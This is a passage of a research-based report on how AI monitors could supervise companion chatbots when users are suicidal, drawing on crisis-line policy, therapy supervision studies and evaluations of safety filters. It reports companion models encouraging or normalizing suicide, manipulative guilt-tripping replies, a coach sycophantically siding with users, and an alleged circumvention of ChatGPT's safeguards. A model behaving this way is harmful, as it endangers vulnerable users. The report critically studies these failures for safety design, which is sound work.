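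The definition leaves room for disagreement. Drapeau points out that the Lifeline has never specified how short a "very short time frame" is or set a clear threshold for sending someone in person. Two counselors can hear the same answers and judge the caller's intent differently. He quotes the psychiatrist Robert Simon, who wrote in 2006 that the word imminence "casts a spell of certitude where none exists." A person's risk can change within hours or even minutes, and nobody can reliably predict when she will act.

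Other agencies use slightly different tests. Scaffidi and colleagues note that the standard for 911 centers requires the caller to indicate a plan as well as intent and capability, while the Lifeline's current definition does not mention a plan. A counselor and a 911 dispatcher could both follow their own rules and still disagree about whether the same caller is at imminent risk.

### An ambiguous conversation

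Suppose a man texts the Lifeline at one in the morning. He has thought about suicide today but has not harmed himself. He wants to die, he has been drinking, and he has the means within reach. When the counselor asks whether he intends to act tonight, he says he doesn't know. His sister is asleep in the next room. He also says he will stop texting if anyone mentions the police.

His desire and capability are clear, his intent is uncertain, and his sister is a possible buffer. He does not clearly meet the definition of imminent risk. But the definition depends on what the counselor believes, so a counselor who thought he was likely to act tonight could reasonably decide that he meets it. This is a good time to consult a supervisor, before anyone has to decide in a hurry.

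The counselor keeps him talking, asks what has changed today, and encourages him to put distance between himself and what he might use. She also asks whether he would wake his sister. If he does, and his sister agrees to stay with him, they can make a safety plan and arrange a follow-up. The center doesn't send anyone, and the Lifeline doesn't require supervisory review.

Now suppose he refuses to wake her and writes that he will kill himself as soon as the conversation ends. He is at imminent risk, so if he turns down every alternative, the counselor must send help without his consent, ideally after a supervisor approves. A mobile crisis team would be better than the police if it could reach him in time, but the counselor may not know whether his town has one. GAO explains that the Lifeline still routes texts by area code, so a man who has kept an old phone number may be texting a center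 several states away.

The decision is much harder if he stops replying while his intent is still unclear. Ashley-Laren Smalls, who used to manage Vibrant's work with 911 centers, told Scaffidi and colleagues that involuntary calls are often complicated because the person has hung up or stopped responding. Fichter notes that centers may intervene when someone with an immediate plan goes quiet, but this man has not described one. He may have fallen asleep or begun an attempt. The policy doesn't specify how long to wait.

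Some evidence suggests that counselors in this position lean toward sending help. Drapeau describes a study of 172 calls from people worried about someone else, in which counselors were more likely to involve emergency services if they were unsure whether an attempt was in progress. If the counselor sends help, the supervisor reviewing her decision will want to know whether she first tried to call the man back, but a decision not to send help may never be reviewed.

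### What could a monitor do without approval?

The Lifeline wrote its policy for trained people, and nobody has tested it as a set of rules for software. The table below is therefore an inference, based on the assumption that a step needs more human control when it is harder to undo and when the user has less chance to refuse it, unless waiting would be dangerous.

| Step | Approval | Reason |
|---|---|---|
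| The monitor sends the companion model a private prompt to ask directly about suicide | None | The user can decline to answer, and an unnecessary question does little harm |
| The monitor offers a helpline or a conversation with a person | None | The user can refuse |
| The monitor alerts a trained person on duty to a possible attempt in progress | None beforehand, but someone reviews the alert later | Delay could be fatal, and a person still makes the next decision |
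| The company contacts a relative or the emergency services without the user's consent | A trained person decides, and a supervisor approves if there is time | Nobody can undo the contact |
| The trained person sends help during an attempt and cannot reach a supervisor | None beyond that person's own judgment, with a review ideally within 72 hours | Waiting for a second opinion could cost a life |

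When the Lifeline's committee rejected prior approval, it removed only the need for a second person. A trained counselor who had talked with the caller still made the decision. If a monitor called an ambulance or the police without approval, no human would have judged the case, so the Lifeline's experience doesn't support a company's argument for letting its monitor do this.

The best argument against requiring human approval is that some companies have no trained person on duty at one in the morning, so nobody would send help. But that is a better reason to hire someone, or to connect the user to a crisis line that already has staff, than to let the software decide. Experienced counselors disagree about what counts as imminent risk.

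A person who reviews an alert also knows less than a counselor does, because he learns about the user secondhand, much as a counselor does when a worried relative calls. The Lifeline requires counselors who get such calls to try to reach the person at risk directly. There is some evidence that direct contact matters. In 2021 data from 163 centers, among dispatches where consent or its absence was recorded, about half were voluntary when the caller was the person at risk, but only 36% were when someone else had called. Relatives may call about more serious cases, but it is also hard to get someone's agreement without talking to him. A reviewer should normally try to talk to the user before contacting anyone else.

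The policy's requirement to ask everyone about suicide should probably not carry over to AI monitors. Counselors ask every caller because, as the Lifeline's guide explains, the caller has contacted a suicide prevention service, whereas someone might open a companion app to talk about a film. A monitor would need some sign of distress before it prompted the question, so it would miss some users whom a counselor would have asked.

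Designers could improve on the Lifeline's review system. A company usually has a record of the whole conversation, so it can check a sample of cases in which the monitor raised no alert or the reviewer decided to do nothing, as well as those in which someone sent help. The monitor could also record its evidence for desire, intent and capability separately. A reviewer looking at the case of the man who stopped texting would then see that the evidence of intent was weak, which a single risk score would not show.

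## How can a supervisor or a monitoring model step in?

A crisis center supervisor who is listening to a call and thinks it is going badly could write the counselor a note, speak to the caller herself or take over the call. Each would change what the caller hears. A company has a similar choice when its monitor flags a conversation. The table lists six forms of intervention, roughly from least to most disruptive.

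| Form | What the caller or user sees | Who speaks | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log for review | Nothing | The counselor or companion model, as before | Nobody reads the log in time |
| Private prompt | Only the next reply, which may be different | The counselor or companion model | The advice comes too late, or the speaker misunderstands or ignores it |
| Visible notice | A warning or banner beside the conversation | The companion model, with a message from the company alongside | The user ignores the notice or feels brushed off |
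| Joining | A new participant | The original speaker and the new one | The person doesn't know whom to answer |
| Pause | The conversation stops, usually with a helpline number | Nobody | The person is left alone at a dangerous moment |
| Takeover | A different speaker | The new speaker | The person has to start again with a stranger, or leaves |

The order of these interventions depends on the situation. A takeover usually changes the conversation more than a pause does, but someone alone at night might rather talk to a stranger than be locked out of the chat.

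Crisis lines use several of these forms, but most of the research on live interruptions comes from training psychotherapists, especially family therapists. Most of their clients were probably not in immediate danger, so the research is better evidence of how people react to interruptions than of whether interruptions save lives.

### From the door knock to the computer screen

In family therapy training, a supervisor often watches the session through a one-way mirror. Scherl and Haley (2000), in *Computer Monitor Supervision*, describe how supervisors' methods developed after these mirrors arrived in the 1950s. At first, a supervisor who spotted a mistake had to walk into the room, or knock and call the trainee out. Either way, the family could see that their therapist needed help. A telephone in the therapy room made it quicker to step in. The supervisor could call to point out, for example,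 that the trainee was ignoring the father, and an experienced trainee could listen, hang up and carry on.

A small earphone then let supervisors advise trainees without the family hearing. But it also made talking so easy that supervisors could say too much, and trainees trying to listen to two people at once could develop "glazed eyes".

Scherl was one of six trainees who disliked the knocks and found the phone distracting. He put a computer screen where the therapist could see it but the clients could not, and another trainee typed the supervisor's suggestions. Each hour-long session had six to 17 messages, most of them seven to nine words long. Therapists usually acted on them within seconds. One was telling a client that she might become a grandmother in a few years when the supervisor suggested asking whether she knew a grandmother she admired. The therapist worked the question into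 the same sentence.

Some suggestions took so long to type that they were useless by the time they were ready. One therapist had to leave the room to ask what "Talk about something sensitive, like her mother" meant. Another ignored a message because he didn't want to lead the exercise it proposed. The supervisor displayed the message again, and the co-therapist led the exercise.

The clients knew that the screen showed suggestions, but they were not supposed to read them. One man sat where he could see the screen, and the team later heard him repeating the messages to his partner.

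This trial was small and run by the people who had set it up, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that the method helps clients. The practical problems are more informative because most of them can also arise when a monitor advises a companion model.

### How trainees and clients reacted

Individual interruptions seem to do little harm. *Ego Development and Student Counselors' Phenomenological Experiences in Live Supervision* (Lloyd-Hazlett and Heyward, 2016) summarizes a study of 65 novice counselors that found minimal differences between unannounced entrances, planned exits, phone calls and no interruption. For *The impact of live supervision on the family therapist's level of immediacy*, Bistline had judges rate six therapists on qualities such as anxiety and responsiveness in the two minutes before and after a supervisor phoned. The ratings showed no significant differences, although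 a study of six people could miss a moderate effect.

Frequent interruptions may make clients less cooperative. *The correlates of phone-in frequency, duration and the number of suggestions made* (Moorehouse and Carr, 1999) found that clients cooperated more in sessions with five or fewer calls from the supervisor. The length of the calls made no measurable difference, and clients tended to cooperate more after calls with at least four suggestions. This could mean that one substantial interruption is better than several small ones, but supervisors may also call more often when a session is already going badly. The results were also mixed, because therapists collaborated less with their clients in the sessions with fewer calls.

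Lloyd-Hazlett and Heyward describe a survey of 160 trainees, some of whom felt that supervisors phoned too much or gave instructions that didn't fit the trainees' own understanding of the client. The nine students they interviewed felt safer knowing that someone could step in. The students were also anxious about performing in front of a supervisor, though many became less so with practice. There is no obvious reason to expect a companion model to get nervous, so this drawback may not apply to software.

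It is less clear how much clients should see of the people behind the mirror. Lloyd-Hazlett and Heyward cite a study of 394 cases in which clients were sometimes confused about who was doing what. Denton, Nakonezny and Burwell (2011), in *The effects of meeting a family therapy supervision team on client satisfaction*, randomly assigned 86 clients to meet or not meet the team at their first session. The clients who met the team were no more satisfied and, if anything, slightly less so. The trial doesn't show how clients would feel if they discovered a team nobody had told them about.

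### Is live advice better than advice afterward?

Most publications on live supervision favor it, but randomized trials have seldom found it better than delayed supervision. *Live Supervision in Psychotherapy Training* (Maaß, Kühne and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 138 publications, of which 87% took a positive view of live supervision and only eight were randomized trials. In those trials, live supervision did better than no supervision in 78% of comparisons, but better than delayed supervision in only 13%. The comparisons covered trainees' skills, patients' outcomes and other measures.

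A newer review, *The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy* (Schreyer, Leithner and colleagues, 2025), found much the same for supervision in general. Supervised therapists were more competent than unsupervised ones by an estimated 0.95 standard deviations, a large effect. When the comparison group received another kind of supervision, the difference was only 0.12 standard deviations and could easily have been due to chance.

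The trial most relevant to AI monitors used on-screen prompts like Scherl's. In *The effects of bug-in-the-eye supervision on therapeutic alliance and therapist competence*, Weck, Jakob and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 23 trainee therapists to receive either live prompts or feedback on a video of the session. Raters who did not know which group a therapist was in watched 195 recordings and judged that therapists with live prompts were more competent and had a stronger alliance, or working relationship, with their patients. But these differences disappeared when the researchers adjusted for each therapist's performance in the first session, so the live group may have started out better. The 42 patients improved about equally in both groups.

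The patients also seem not to have minded the prompts. *Patients' and therapists' experiences of general change mechanisms* (2018), a further analysis of the same trial, found that patients' ratings of the alliance and of their sessions changed similarly over time in the two groups.

How the supervisor delivers advice may matter too. In a doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Direct Supervision on Therapist Behavior*, Thurber (2005) found that phone calls changed therapists' behavior less than an earpiece or a screen did. Only the screen appeared to keep therapists following the treatment protocol in later sessions.

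These results do not mean that a crisis line could replace live advice with a meeting the next day. A trainee who hears after a session that she ignored the father can include him the following week, but a caller in the middle of a suicide attempt may not have another conversation. The trials mainly tested whether therapists learned and patients recovered over time, so they can't show how often a supervisor prevents a disaster.

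There is very little research on crises themselves. Charles, Ticheli-Kallikas and colleagues (2005), in *Crisis Management during "Live" Supervision*, describe only two cases, one involving a client with suicidal thoughts. They recommend an open process in which trainees and supervisors can all be heard. This is sensible, but two cases cannot show whether it works better than a supervisor giving orders.

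The therapy research gives mild support for sending a companion model short written prompts about ordinary problems and keeping visible interruptions for rarer, more serious ones. Software also avoids some of the difficulties Scherl and Haley had. A company can briefly delay the companion model's reply until the advice is ready, and the model doesn't have to read while listening to someone.

### Keeping a log

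A monitor disrupts a conversation least when it records a concern for someone to read later. Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with more than 25,000 clinicians, does this alongside live monitoring. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's AI coach, which patients can use between therapy sessions. The coach held 352,649 conversations over about ten months.

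A separate model scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy and safety. Psychologists and social workers then read some of the conversations. They prioritize those with a safety alert and more often review those that scored badly or ran unusually long. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations to look for problems the software missed.

Scult and colleagues argue that having a clinician approve every reply would be less safe than it sounds. They cite research in which even motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than half an hour. A reviewer who has read hundreds of harmless replies might well miss the dangerous one. Human reviewers were about four times as likely to find problems in a conversation if the automated scorer had flagged it as poor, so the scores did help them decide where to look.

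Reviewing logs can also reveal problems that develop too slowly to trigger an alarm. Grow Therapy's clinicians noticed that the coach tended to take the user's side in quarrels with other people. It was adopting the user's view over many messages, so the company gave it less of the earlier conversation to read. Scult and colleagues report that this helped, but a monitor may need that same history to recognize danger. A company might therefore want to let its monitor read more of the earlier conversation than its companion model does.

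A log helps the user only if somebody acts on it. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. Their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that the company's moderation system flagged 377 messages in his ChatGPT conversations for self-harm, including 23 with more than 90% confidence, but that OpenAI never stopped a conversation in response. These figures come from the family's complaint rather than a court's findings.

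In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. The company argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safety measures.

Both sides' numbers could be correct, because ChatGPT could have repeatedly recommended help while a separate system recorded hundreds of warnings that led to no further action. If so, the case resembles the crisis calls that Mishara's team overheard before it had permission to act, and more accurate detection alone would not have solved the problem. A hundredth referral is also unlikely to succeed after 99 have failed, so a monitor should keep track of what the companion model has already tried.

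### Giving the companion model private advice

*EmoAgent* is one of the more detailed attempts to build a supervisor that advises a companion model during a conversation. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *EmoAgent*, call the supervising part EmoGuard. It works like this:

1. After every three turns, three AI modules read the conversation. One looks for distress, another looks for distorted thinking, and another suggests where the conversation could go.
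2. A manager module combines their findings into brief advice that suits the character the companion model is playing.
3. The companion model receives the advice and writes its next reply.

The researchers can also update the system between rounds of testing. An AI model playing a psychologist reads the conversations that went badly and picks out likely causes, such as an upsetting phrase, which the three modules then take into account.

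Qiu and colleagues tested EmoGuard with two characters from the companion platform Character.AI, a domineering chief executive named Alex Volkov and a person possessed by a demon. OpenAI's model GPT-4o simulated users with depression and filled in a standard depression questionnaire before and after each conversation. The researchers counted how often the score rose by at least five points out of 27, a clinically meaningful worsening. This happened in 9.4% of conversations with Volkov and 4.2% of those with the possessed character without EmoGuard, and in none with it.

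Qiu and colleagues say they chose these characters because the rates of serious worsening had been 29.2% and 8.3% in an earlier test, but they do not explain in the main text why the rates in this experiment were so much lower before EmoGuard had done anything. If the results can vary that much from one run to the next, chance may account for some of the improvement. A language model's answers to a depression questionnaire are also weak evidence of how a depressed person would feel after talking to Volkov. The experiment does suggest that a companion model can use private advice without abandoning its character. In the researchers' example, Volkov becomes less harsh but still sounds like himself.

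The content of the advice probably matters a great deal. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Singapore's media and technology regulator, tested six products between May and July 2026 in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. One AI model played users who were thinking about suicide or planning it, and another judged the 960 conversations. The second model judged that the general chatbot Grok 4.3 recognized the danger in 85% of its conversations, but also that 82.5% of its conversations contained five or more instances of harmful behavior, such as reinforcing a harmful belief or discouraging human contact.

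A private prompt with only the words "this user may be suicidal" would presumably have done little for Grok, which usually seemed to have detected the risk already. A better prompt would include specific instructions, such as "ask whether he is safe right now, and don't discuss the plan".

The companion model may also ignore the advice, as the therapist who didn't like the proposed exercise did, so the monitor needs to read the next reply too. If that reply doesn't ask the question, the monitor can repeat the prompt once and then move to something stronger. EmoGuard checks every three turns, which seems too slow for this because a user could disclose a suicide attempt just after a check.

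Users can also see advice that was meant to be private. Grow Therapy's testers try to trick its coach into revealing its hidden instructions, and users of other systems might do the same out of curiosity. A monitor's prompts should not make a user who reads them feel insulted or deceived. "He may be in danger, so ask him gently" meets this standard, but "keep him calm until we can get someone" probably does not.

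### Showing the user a warning

A monitor can show the user a warning without relying on the companion model to change its reply. When SHIELD, the prototype that checks for manipulation and unhealthy attachment, flags a reply, the user sees both the reply and a warning.

To test it, Ben-Zion and colleagues put 100 artificial prompts to five language models and obtained 498 usable conversations, each with one message and one reply. A team member with experience as a psychotherapist labeled all of them.

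| | SHIELD added a warning | SHIELD did not |
|---|---|---|
| **The clinician judged the reply inappropriate** | 38 | 26 |
| **The clinician judged the reply appropriate** | 22 | 411 |

The table omits one appropriate reply because of a technical failure. SHIELD caught 38 of the 64 inappropriate replies, a sensitivity of 59.4%. Its specificity was 94.9%.

Ben-Zion and colleagues report that SHIELD reduced the rate of concerning content from 12.9% to 5.2%. They get these percentages by dividing the 64 inappropriate replies, and the 26 that SHIELD missed, by 498. This counts the other 38 as harmless because SHIELD flagged them, but the user would still read them. Suppose a lonely user says goodnight and the companion model answers that it can't bear to be left alone. A warning underneath might help him see the reply as manipulative, or he might feel protective of the companion and resent the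 warning. The study had no users, so nobody knows which is more likely, and the figures measure how well SHIELD detects bad replies rather than how much harm it prevents.

SHIELD caught 59.4% of the inappropriate replies when its instructions fully defined each kind of harm, but only 29.7% when they just named the categories. Llama Guard 4, Meta's more general-purpose safety classifier, caught none. A filter that a company already uses to block obviously dangerous chatbot content may therefore not detect guilt-tripping.

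Someone in danger may need a notice even when the companion model is behaving well. The crisis banner in Anthropic's Claude is meant for such cases. In December 2025, Anthropic explained that the classifier behind the banner also looks for fictional scenarios centered on suicide or self-harm. Some novelists will see unnecessary banners, but the choice is reasonable because people can describe their own plans through a character.

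The banner lets the user keep talking, but it is easy to ignore. A person who has just said he feels like a burden may see a list of phone numbers as confirmation that he is one, particularly if it appears every few messages. Claude can soften this by acknowledging the banner and asking the user about it, much as a good counselor explains why she is suggesting another service.

### Stopping a harmful reply

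A warning under a harmful reply is a strange compromise when the company could have withheld the reply. The Canadian AI institute Mila and ROOST, an organization that supports open-source safety tools, have released a small classifier for companies that want to withhold such replies. According to ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail*, it looks for replies that encourage suicide or explain how to attempt it. It is fast enough to use inside the chat software and can run on an ordinary computer.

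The guardrail only detects such replies. The developer has to decide whether to block them, have the companion model generate another or show a prepared message instead. Any of these would normally be less disruptive than a pause, because the user would see only a different answer or a short delay.

In early tests, the guardrail was almost perfect on 1,200 artificial examples. Its sensitivity was about 89% on a smaller set of indirect and coded examples written by people. This drop is not surprising, since its training examples were also artificial. Real conversations could be even harder, and Mila and ROOST say they have not yet confirmed that the guardrail works well on real chatbot replies.

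The guardrail also reads only one reply at a time and never the user's message. If a user describes a plan to die and the companion model answers "that sounds peaceful", the answer looks harmless by itself. The guardrail also wouldn't flag a polite but useless reply to a user who says he will kill himself tonight. Mila and ROOST plan versions that read users' messages and longer conversations. Until then, a company would also need a monitor that reads users' messages.

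### Pausing the conversation

Grow Therapy's live monitor can go further and stop the chat. Each message from the user goes to two models at the same time. The coach writes a reply while the safety model checks for suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, violence at home and medical emergencies. What happens next depends on how serious the concern is:

- If there is no safety concern, the user gets the coach's reply.
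- At lower levels of concern, the system asks the user about his safety and offers relevant resources. Someone who mentions a troubled relationship, for example, might get a question about whether he feels safe at home.
- At higher levels, such as active suicidal thoughts, the system pauses the conversation, shows the number of the 988 Lifeline and alerts the user's therapist. The therapist decides whether the user can have the coach back.

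The system initially paused conversations too readily. Clinicians reading the logs found that it was interrupting people with symptoms resembling panic and sending them to crisis resources. A person in a panic attack may be convinced that he is dying, so an unexpected crisis message could easily make things worse. The company adjusted the thresholds, and Scult and colleagues report that needless interruptions became less common without the system missing more cases of real danger.

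They give no figures to support this, and they don't report how often the monitor paused a conversation, how many pauses were false alarms, how many dangerous conversations it missed or how quickly therapists responded. The large number of conversations shows that a company can run such a system at scale, but not that it is accurate. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, another advises it and the fifth is collaborating with it on research. They may well be right about the improvement, but outside researchers would need the missing numbers to check.

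Pausing the coach goes against what crisis lines normally do. A 988 counselor tries to stay with a caller until help arrives, but Grow Therapy's monitor withdraws the coach when the user seems to be in most danger. The company can reasonably justify this because it never designed the coach to handle crises and the user has a therapist who already knows him. But the therapist may be asleep, and the user may not want to call a stranger at 988.

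Most companion apps have no therapist to alert, so a pause would leave the user with only a phone number. A usage limit has already caused a similar pause by accident. In *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People*, Hepburn describes telling Claude that she was suicidal and needed help right away. She had used up her messages, so she got a notice that she had reached her limit until 1 p.m. and might be able to continue with a different model. Hepburn was testing the software, but someone who was suicidal could have received the same notice.

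A user whose access is paused can also open another chatbot. Scult and colleagues acknowledge this but believe that their clients appreciate having a supervised tool that knows their situation. That may ordinarily be true, but someone who has just lost access because he talked about suicide might be more inclined to try a different product, and he may say less next time.

A pause therefore seems justified mainly when the companion model is making things worse, or when a person is ready to respond quickly. Otherwise the company could restrict the companion model to a few safe tasks, such as asking whether the user is alone and helping him contact someone. That would stop the open-ended conversation without abandoning him.

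### Joining and taking over

A supervisor who walks into a therapy session can see the clients properly and speak to them herself. But Scherl and Haley warn that this can undermine the trainee, because it signals to the family that someone else is really in charge. Professional pride isn't at stake with a companion model, but the user may still lose confidence in it when a person steps in, and he may wonder whether that person has read everything he wrote.

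None of the AI systems above brings a person into the same chat as the companion model. A company that tried this would need to decide who answers the user. The person and the companion model could easily contradict each other, especially if the model kept replying instantly while the person was still typing. The simplest arrangement would be for the companion model to introduce the person and then stay silent unless the person asked for its help, though joining in this way would be almost the same as a takeover.

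OpenAI has used a version of takeover in ChatGPT, which can route a sensitive conversation to a different model. The therapy studies above provide little guidance on takeover because they mostly examined supervisors who gave advice and left the trainee in the conversation.

The case for a takeover is strongest when a companion model is itself causing harm. Liao and colleagues ran 240 conversations in which a simulated user told Character.AI or Replika, another companion app, about an explicit plan for suicide. In 70.8% of them, the companion glorified or normalized suicide, encouraged the user to go further or gave harmful instructions at least once. A company has little reason to let a model continue a conversation in which it has just encouraged someone to die, even if advice from a monitor might correct some of its responses.

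### Should a companion stay in character?

People who use companion apps often talk to a character with a name, a history and a particular way of speaking. Most interventions could break the illusion of talking to that character, and companies disagree about whether this matters in a crisis.

Hepburn recounts an argument from a May 2024 episode of the technology podcast *Hard Fork* about what an AI companion should do when a user talks about self-harm. Alex Cardinell, the founder of the companion app Nomi, wanted the companion to keep speaking as itself instead of resorting to "corporate-speak", and to work out what would help the user most. The journalist Casey Newton thought this was a clear case for the company to intervene and provide resources. He called the idea that staying in character mattered most "kind of absurd".

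Cardinell has a point about tone, since someone who has confided in a character for months may feel rejected if its replies suddenly read like a leaflet. Mishara's team also found that crisis calls went better when counselors showed empathy and made good contact with the caller, which suggests that a warm, familiar voice could be worth keeping.

But Liao and colleagues' results do not support the idea that today's companion characters offer better comfort. With users who were thinking about suicide, companion apps provided nonjudgmental listening 60% as often as general chatbots did. They referred users to crisis help at a rate of 5.4%, compared with 82.9% for general chatbots.

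The study can't show that playing a character causes the problem, because the products also differ in their models, training and instructions. Grok was not playing a character and still did about as badly as the companion apps. A more suitable character did not help. Among the three characters tested on Character.AI, the proportion of conversations with at least five instances of harmful behavior was 85.0% for a best friend, 86.7% for a bully and 92.5% for a therapist. The simulated users were designed for Singapore, and a single AI model judged every conversation, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

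Newton's stronger objection is about who decides. Cardinell wanted to leave the decision to the companion, the model most involved in the fiction and possibly the least able to judge it. A company could answer this objection and keep the character's voice by using a separate monitor. The monitor could decide that the user needs help and show a banner in the company's name, while the character says in its own words that it is worried and wants him to call someone. Qiu and colleagues' experiment with Volkov suggests that a model can at least change its behavior while keeping its style.

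Some characters would have to change more than others. A bully character must stop bullying a user who wants to die, even if the user chose that character. A character that claims to be a therapist should say plainly that it is an AI and has no clinical training. According to Hepburn, two teenagers at the center of lawsuits against Character.AI had talked to characters that presented themselves as mental health professionals. John Torous, a psychiatrist who directs digital psychiatry at a Harvard teaching hospital, told her that people need to know whether they are talking to a person or a chatbot, or they won't share what they are going through.

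A fair test of Cardinell's view would use the same companion model and character for every user and change only what happens after someone mentions suicide. In one group the model would offer help in the character's voice, and in the other it would drop the role before offering help. Researchers could then compare how many people in each group accepted the help and how many closed the app.

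## How many alarms will be false, and what do they cost?

Any of these interventions can reach someone who didn't need it. How often this happens depends partly on the monitor's accuracy, and even more on how rare the danger is. When danger is rare, a monitor can correctly leave 99% of safe users alone and most of its alarms can still be false.

### Why rare danger produces false alarms

Suppose a companion app has one million users in a week and 0.15% of them, or 1,500 people, are in danger. The app's monitor has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 1,350 of them and misses 150. The other 998,500 users are safe, but the monitor's specificity is 99%, so it also flags 1% of them, or 9,985 people. Only about 12% of its 11,335 alarms are correct.

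The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]

Prevalence is the share of users who are in danger. Prevalence × sensitivity is the share of all users who set off a correct alarm, and (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity) is the share who set off a false one.

Improving the monitor's sensitivity would barely raise the share of its alarms that are correct. If it caught all 1,500 people in danger, that share would be 13%. If it instead flagged only 0.1% of safe users, the share would be about 57%.

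The same monitor would look much better in a place where danger was more common:

| Share of people in danger | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 0.15% | 12% |
| 1% | 48% |
| 5% | 83% |
| 40% | 98% |

The last row is close to the situation on a crisis line. In the project led by Kalafat and Gould, counselors judged that about 40% of the callers they assessed were suicidal. A supervisor who worries about a caller is therefore much more likely to be right than an equally skilled monitor that flags a user of a general chatbot. This limits what crisis lines can teach about false alarms, because their supervisors have never had to look for danger among people who mostly want help with everyday tasks.

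An app for people with mental health problems would fall somewhere in between. In the audit of the chatbot Ash, the conversations about suicide or self-harm that the monitor missed made up 0.4% of the sample by themselves.

### Where the 0.15% comes from

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI called this an initial analysis and warned that the numbers could change materially. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million that February but did not update the 0.15%. If the share was unchanged, about 1.35 million people a week were having such conversations.

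False alarms also make it hard to measure how many users are in danger. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Simply counting the alarms in the example above would suggest that 1.1% of users were in danger, more than seven times the true figure. OpenAI does not explain in its announcement how it corrected for such errors, so the real share could be well above or below 0.15%.

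The estimate also doesn't measure imminent risk. A user may describe a plan without intending to act on it soon, so a crisis line would consider sending an ambulance for fewer people. If a monitor were meant to flag only those people, an even smaller share of its alarms would be correct unless its false alarm rate was also much lower. On the other hand, the 0.15% leaves out users who only hint at a plan.

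### How accurate are existing filters?

*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the best published results. The filter it describes was made by Verily, a health technology company that paid for the study and employs eight of the nine authors. The filter, a language model with clinical instructions, first decides whether a message shows a crisis, then sorts the crisis into one or more of eight types, such as suicide, psychosis or abuse.

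For the main test, the researchers used language models to write 1,800 messages, half of them showing a crisis. Two clinicians labeled the messages. The filter caught 891 of the 900 crisis messages, a sensitivity of 99.0%, and wrongly flagged seven of the other 900, a specificity of 99.2%.

The researchers then tested the filter on 794 messages about suicide and self-harm from a public NVIDIA dataset. Half showed a crisis. Sensitivity was about the same at 98.2%, but specificity fell to 85.9%, because the filter wrongly flagged 56 of the 397 safe messages.

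The first test was probably too easy. Its safe messages were about things like appointments, insurance and picking up medication, which are hard to confuse with a suicide threat. About 91% of the crisis messages were direct, such as "I want to kill myself". The two clinicians agreed almost perfectly on the labels, which also suggests that few cases were difficult. A monitor on a companion app has to deal with grief, fiction, jokes about deadlines and memories of a bad year long ago. None of the messages in either test came from real users, and the filter saw each message without the conversation around it.

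Nelson and colleagues calculated what share of the filter's alarms would be correct if crisis messages were less common than in their tests. The last row of this table extends their calculation to OpenAI's figure of 0.05% of messages.

| Share of messages that show a crisis | Correct alarms, using rates from the 1,800 messages | Correct alarms, using rates from the 794 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87% | 27% |
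| 2% | 72% | 12% |
| 1% | 56% | 7% |
| 0.5% | 38% | 3% |
| 0.05% | 6% | 0.3% |

The last row is a little too pessimistic because Verily's filter screens for eight kinds of crisis, while OpenAI's figure covers only suicide. But even the more favorable column has far more false alarms than most people would expect from a sensitivity and specificity of 99%. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the filter should not act by itself and that a person should check its alarms.

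The filter also put 88 of the 898 messages it flagged into at least one wrong category. This matters if the response depends on the category, because someone who is afraid of her partner needs a different helpline from someone who wants to die.

Positive predictive value alone is a poor basis for choosing a monitor, because a monitor can score well on it and still miss many crises. Nelson and colleagues also tested OpenAI's general moderation filter, which wrongly flagged one of the 900 safe messages in the first set. If 0.5% of messages showed a crisis, 68% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 38% for Verily's. But it missed 523 of the 900 crisis messages. Some of these were about problems it was not designed to detect, such as neglect. Even among suicidal messages, though, it caught only 67.5%, while Verily's caught 94.4%.

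If a monitor's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, a larger share of its alarms will be false when bad cases are rarer. In a test of SHIELD, the prototype that adds warnings to manipulative replies, 38 of its 60 warnings (63%) were correct, but almost 13% of the replies in that test were inappropriate. If only 0.15% of cases were bad, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. This is only an illustration, since SHIELD doesn't look for suicidal users and nobody knows how common manipulative replies are in real companion apps. Ben-Zion and colleagues found that the shorter instructions that halved SHIELD's sensitivity also cut its false warnings from 4.6% to 2.4% of conversations.

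### Measuring false alarms properly

Small tests can't measure specificity precisely enough for an app with millions of users. Seven false alarms in 900 safe messages are consistent with a true rate of about 0.4% to 1.6%. At rates in that range, the app in the first example would wrongly flag about 4,000 to 16,000 people a week. To be reasonably confident that a monitor wrongly flags fewer than one safe message in 10,000, a company would need to test it on about 30,000 safe messages and get no false alarms.

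Almost all real conversations are safe, so the company can estimate the false alarm rate by running the monitor on a large random sample and having clinicians read only the conversations it flags. Measuring sensitivity, the share of dangerous conversations the monitor catches, takes much more work because somebody has to look for danger among the conversations it didn't flag.

Companies can also test their monitors on safe conversations that are hard to recognize as safe. Grow Therapy, whose monitor used to send some panicking users to crisis resources, now has test conversations that check for needless escalation, according to Scult and colleagues. A company would learn more about its monitor's false alarms from test conversations with a novelist, a grieving widow and a teenager who exaggerates than from 900 messages about appointments and insurance.

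### Do human listeners do better?

Mishara's team cut its list of more than 180 suspected suicide attempts to 33, fewer than one in five. The listeners were trained and had heard whole conversations, so a monitor that raises many doubtful alarms is not necessarily worse than a person.

Some of the doubtful calls the researchers left out may have been real attempts, so this does not show that their first impressions were wrong more than 80% of the time. Leaving those calls out was sensible in a study meant to describe clear cases, but a supervisor who waited until there was no reasonable doubt would act too late for some callers.

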